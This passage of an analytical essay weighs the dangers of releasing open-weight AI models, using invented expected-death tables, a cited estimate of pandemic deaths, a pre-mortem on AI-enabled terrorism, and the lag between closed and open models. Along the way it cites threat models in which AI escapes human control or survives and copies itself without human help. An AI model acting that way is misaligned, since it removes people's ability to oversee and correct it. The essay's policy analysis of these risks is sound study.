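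Gomes also argues that restrictions push people towards suppliers that nobody supervises. Between October 2024 and May 2025, one smuggling network moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips restricted by American export controls. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their employer had banned.

These examples show that some people evade controls, but they don't show how many people the controls stopped. A smuggler also can't supply a model whose weights have never left the developer. The argument is stronger against a ban in a single country. An American ban on publishing weights would leave Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 available, and their developers could keep improving them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers credit China's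 embrace of open models with narrowing its gap with the United States.

Gomes defends release only with controls, and proposes chips that record and verify what they run, along with an international body loosely modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. This would take years at best, and chips already in use would still run whatever their owners wanted.

The argument about power also has a gap, because publishing a model gives outsiders its abilities but doesn't let them see what a developer is doing with a better model of its own. For example, nobody could have learned by downloading GLM-5.3 what Anthropic used Model 2 for. An independent auditor with full access to the company's records could find out without anyone publishing weights.

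### What a release adds

The debate often centres on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people could already do with the internet, existing models and other tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) set out this way of judging releases. A model that answers thousands of dangerous questions can still have a low marginal risk if an equally good model has been available for a year. The estimate also has to count defences, because a release adds less danger if a supplier or a software update would stop the attack anyway.

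The estimated added risk of releasing a model depends on which earlier model it is compared with. If ten successive releases each raise a group's chance of success by 10% of its previous value, each increase looks minor, but together they multiply the chance by about 2.6 (1.1<sup>10</sup>). A developer who compares each new model only with the last one will keep finding that it is safe to publish.

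Open models can also be compared with closed models that still have their limits. Those limits vary a good deal by type of attack. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that in November the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, including mass-casualty bombings and strikes on the electrical grid. If ordinary chatbots already provide such plans, an open model adds little. It adds much more in virology, where developers' classifiers now block most of the sensitive questions.

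### An illustrative sum

A simple formula shows what the two sides disagree about. Expected deaths per year, *D*, are

*D* = *N* × *p* × *s* × *H*

where *N* is the number of people or groups with an unrestricted model, *p* is the chance that each tries to use it for a mass attack in a given year, *s* is how much the model adds to an attempt's chance of success, and *H* is the number of deaths if the attempt succeeds. All the numbers below are invented.

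| | A few developers | Many individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of an unrestricted model (*N*) | 10 | 100,000 |
| Chance that each tries in a year (*p*) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Added chance of success (*s*) | 10% | 0.5% |
| Deaths if it succeeds (*H*) | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths per year (*D*) | 100 | 50 |

On these numbers the few developers are twice as dangerous as the many individuals, although the individuals make an attempt every year on average and the developers only one every hundred years. Small changes reverse the order:

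| Changed assumption | A few developers | Everyone a release reaches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 |
| Better models raise the individuals' added chance of success to 2% | 100 | 200 |
| Outside inspection cuts the developers' chance of trying to 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 50 |
| One in 100 successful attacks by individuals starts a pandemic that kills 10 million | 100 | About 550 |
| The release also reaches 5,000 companies with laboratories | 100 | 300 |

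The last row assumes that one such company in 100,000 attempts an attack each year, that the model adds 5% to its chance of success, and that a successful attack kills 100,000 people. These companies have the staff and equipment that individuals lack, but they can't get an unrestricted model of their own unless somebody publishes or sells one. The usual picture of open release, as a contest between a few strong holders and many weak ones, leaves them out.

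If an equally capable open model is already available, however, a new release might add only 0.05% to an individual's chance of success, and the individuals' total falls from 50 to 5. Both sides can therefore be right, because wide release can be the greater danger for the first open model to reach a dangerous level, and concentrated control for the tenth.

Publishing a model also adds the dangers in the two columns together, because the developers keep their own unrestricted versions. With the starting numbers, a release would make people safer only if it cut the danger from developers by more than half. Outside inspection of the developers seems a more direct way to do that. The calculation leaves out everyday benefits such as cheaper software and medical research, which could justify some added risk.

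### An estimate with real figures

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that publishing models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only closed models with good safeguards had that ability. Most of these deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay puts at 30 million deaths.

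The essay gives this added chance as somewhat more than 0.1% a year. At exactly 0.1%, the average would be

30 million × 0.001 = 30,000 deaths a year

so reaching 100,000 takes an added chance of about 0.33%, or some pandemics worse than COVID-19. That looks high beside the 0.2% that Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave for any major human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidents included. But even a tenth of the essay's estimate would be 10,000 deaths a year.

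Despite this, the essay argues against campaigning to stop such releases. It calls them "a large tax in blood", but judges that they probably reduce a greater danger, which is that advanced AI escapes human control. Open models help outside researchers work on that problem and make the public more aware of it. The essay's rough estimate is that AI will kill 20% of humanity on average, mostly through such a loss of control. With 8 billion people, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths, and

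100,000 ÷ 1.6 billion = 1/16,000

A release would therefore make up for a year of extra deaths if it lowered the larger risk by one part in 16,000. Because the figure for the larger risk is so big, almost any benefit to safety research outweighs the pandemics. But if releases speed up AI development in general, which the essay accepts they might, an equally small increase in the larger risk would double the harm. The conclusion depends on whether releases slightly raise or lower the larger risk, which nobody has measured.

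One reply to the essay said that safety researchers mostly used small open models and had hardly used the largest ones then available. If so, a developer could publish its smaller models, keep the most capable one closed and preserve most of the benefit to research. The essayist expected researchers to move to somewhat bigger models over time.

The essay's answer would be different for stronger models. In its forecast, open release becomes harmful once models speed up progress in AI methods by a factor of about 1.5, can survive and copy themselves without human help, or substantially speed up research on new biological weapons. By August 2026 Anthropic was reporting that AI significantly accelerated the company's research, though by less than a factor of two. Closed models may therefore be close to the first threshold, and open models usually follow within months.

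### What the first major attack might look like

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, Casper, Juelich and their co-authors imagine that such an attack has happened and ask which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might have led to it. They describe two hypothetical attacks and make nine falsifiable predictions.

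A major attack is one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which resembles the definition in California's law. Casper told Pazzanese that such an attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. Developers and government institutes worry most about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. A cyberattack could pass the threshold through damage alone.

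Casper's prediction could well come true, but that wouldn't settle the argument about release. A developer's helpful-only model is presumably a closed model with poor safeguards, so an attack by a company insider would fit the prediction as well as an attack by an outsider using a downloaded model. Only an attack using a closed model with strong safeguards would clearly contradict it.

Many terrorism researchers expect attackers to keep using simple weapons. According to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from an American think tank, guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Groups prefer methods they know will work, because a failed experiment wastes money and can expose the whole network to the police. Most also have supporters they don't want to kill, and a disease could spread to them. The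 brief predicts that AI will make less skilled attackers modestly more competent. It makes an exception for cults and people who want society to collapse, since they have no supporters to protect.

A modest gain in attackers' competence could still cause many deaths. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion piece by Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, compares pairs of attacks. The Boston Marathon bombing killed 5 people and the Oklahoma City bombing 168. The San Bernardino shooting killed 14, and the Islamic State's attacks in Paris killed 130. Brobst attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, which AI can help with. The comparison is rough because the Paris attackers also had an organisation's support. Still, both deadlier attacks would pass Belfer's threshold for deaths, and neither used an exotic weapon.

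The Belfer predictions cover cyber, biological and chemical attacks, so they don't conflict with expecting guns and bombs to remain more common. Juelich, who co-wrote the pre-mortem, has interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian extremist group, who said they began using AI years ago. Broekaret and Clarke, who study the Islamic State's use of AI, reject both naive optimism and predictions of pandemonium. They think AI is especially useful to scattered groups and lone attackers because it makes an attack easier to plan.

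War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* predicts that freely available open models will drive many of the lesser risks from non-state violence. But several of the best-known cases so far involved a closed model, so holding back open weights would have made no difference to them. Police said that the man behind a vehicle explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025 had used ChatGPT, and Indian investigators reportedly say the same of a suspect in a bombing in Delhi that November. People use familiar tools, and the limits on an ordinary chatbot may not stop them from getting help with simple weapons.

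In the illustrative calculation, this research mainly bears on how many people would try a mass attack. If one individual in a million tried each year, rather than one in 100,000, the expected deaths from attacks by individuals would fall from 50 to 5. The research is less informative about companies and developers, whose motives might be money, blackmail or political power. A low average also doesn't rule out an exceptional group like Aum Shinrikyo. Kempkey and colleagues think an increase in conflicts other than those between great powers would probably raise the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, partly because AI capabilities would spread and help attackers plan, though they are especially uncertain about biology.

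### How far open models trail, and what the delay is worth

The evidence supports fairly well the claim that open models trail closed ones by less than a year. In late 2025, Casper put the gap at "just a few months" on common tests, but warned against relying too heavily on such tests. The AI Security Institute later reported a gap of 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks.

The gap looks wider on the hardest tasks, such as the browser attacks that Kimi K3 failed to carry out in July 2026. But it can apparently close quickly, since a smaller version of GLM-5.3 carried out one such attack only weeks later, in a different test.

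These comparisons start from the day a closed model goes on sale, so they understate the developer's lead. If a company uses a model internally for three months before release and an open model matches it six months after release, the company has had a nine-month lead. A model that never goes on sale doesn't appear in the comparisons. A shorter lag between closed and open models gives defenders less time, but it also shortens the period in which a few companies have abilities that nobody else can match.

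For cyber defence, a few months can be very valuable. A large software company can use a closed model to find its own flaws and repair them before attackers have a comparable tool, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos to selected defenders first. The benefit reaches a small hospital only if it installs the repairs. Most other defences take longer than the lag:

| Defence | Time it needs | Finished within 4 to 7 months? |
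|---|---|---|
| The US DNA screening policy of November 2026 | About 11 months to take full effect | No |
| A laboratory trial of how much a model helps beginners | More than a year, judging by the first | No |
| Most measures in the proposed SAFE AI Act | 18 months after it becomes law | No |

The lag between closed and open models was measured for hacking, and it could be different for biology. If it is similar, a biological defence started when a dangerous closed model appears will be ready only after an equivalent open model is available. Governments would have to start earlier, based on a forecast. They have rarely acted that early, and the replacement American DNA policy came 15 months late.

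Delaying a release has some value even if nobody uses the time to prepare, because it postpones the attacks that the release would make possible. Under the starting assumptions of the illustrative calculation, a six-month delay avoids about 25 expected deaths. It avoids almost none if another developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, which no developer can prevent alone.
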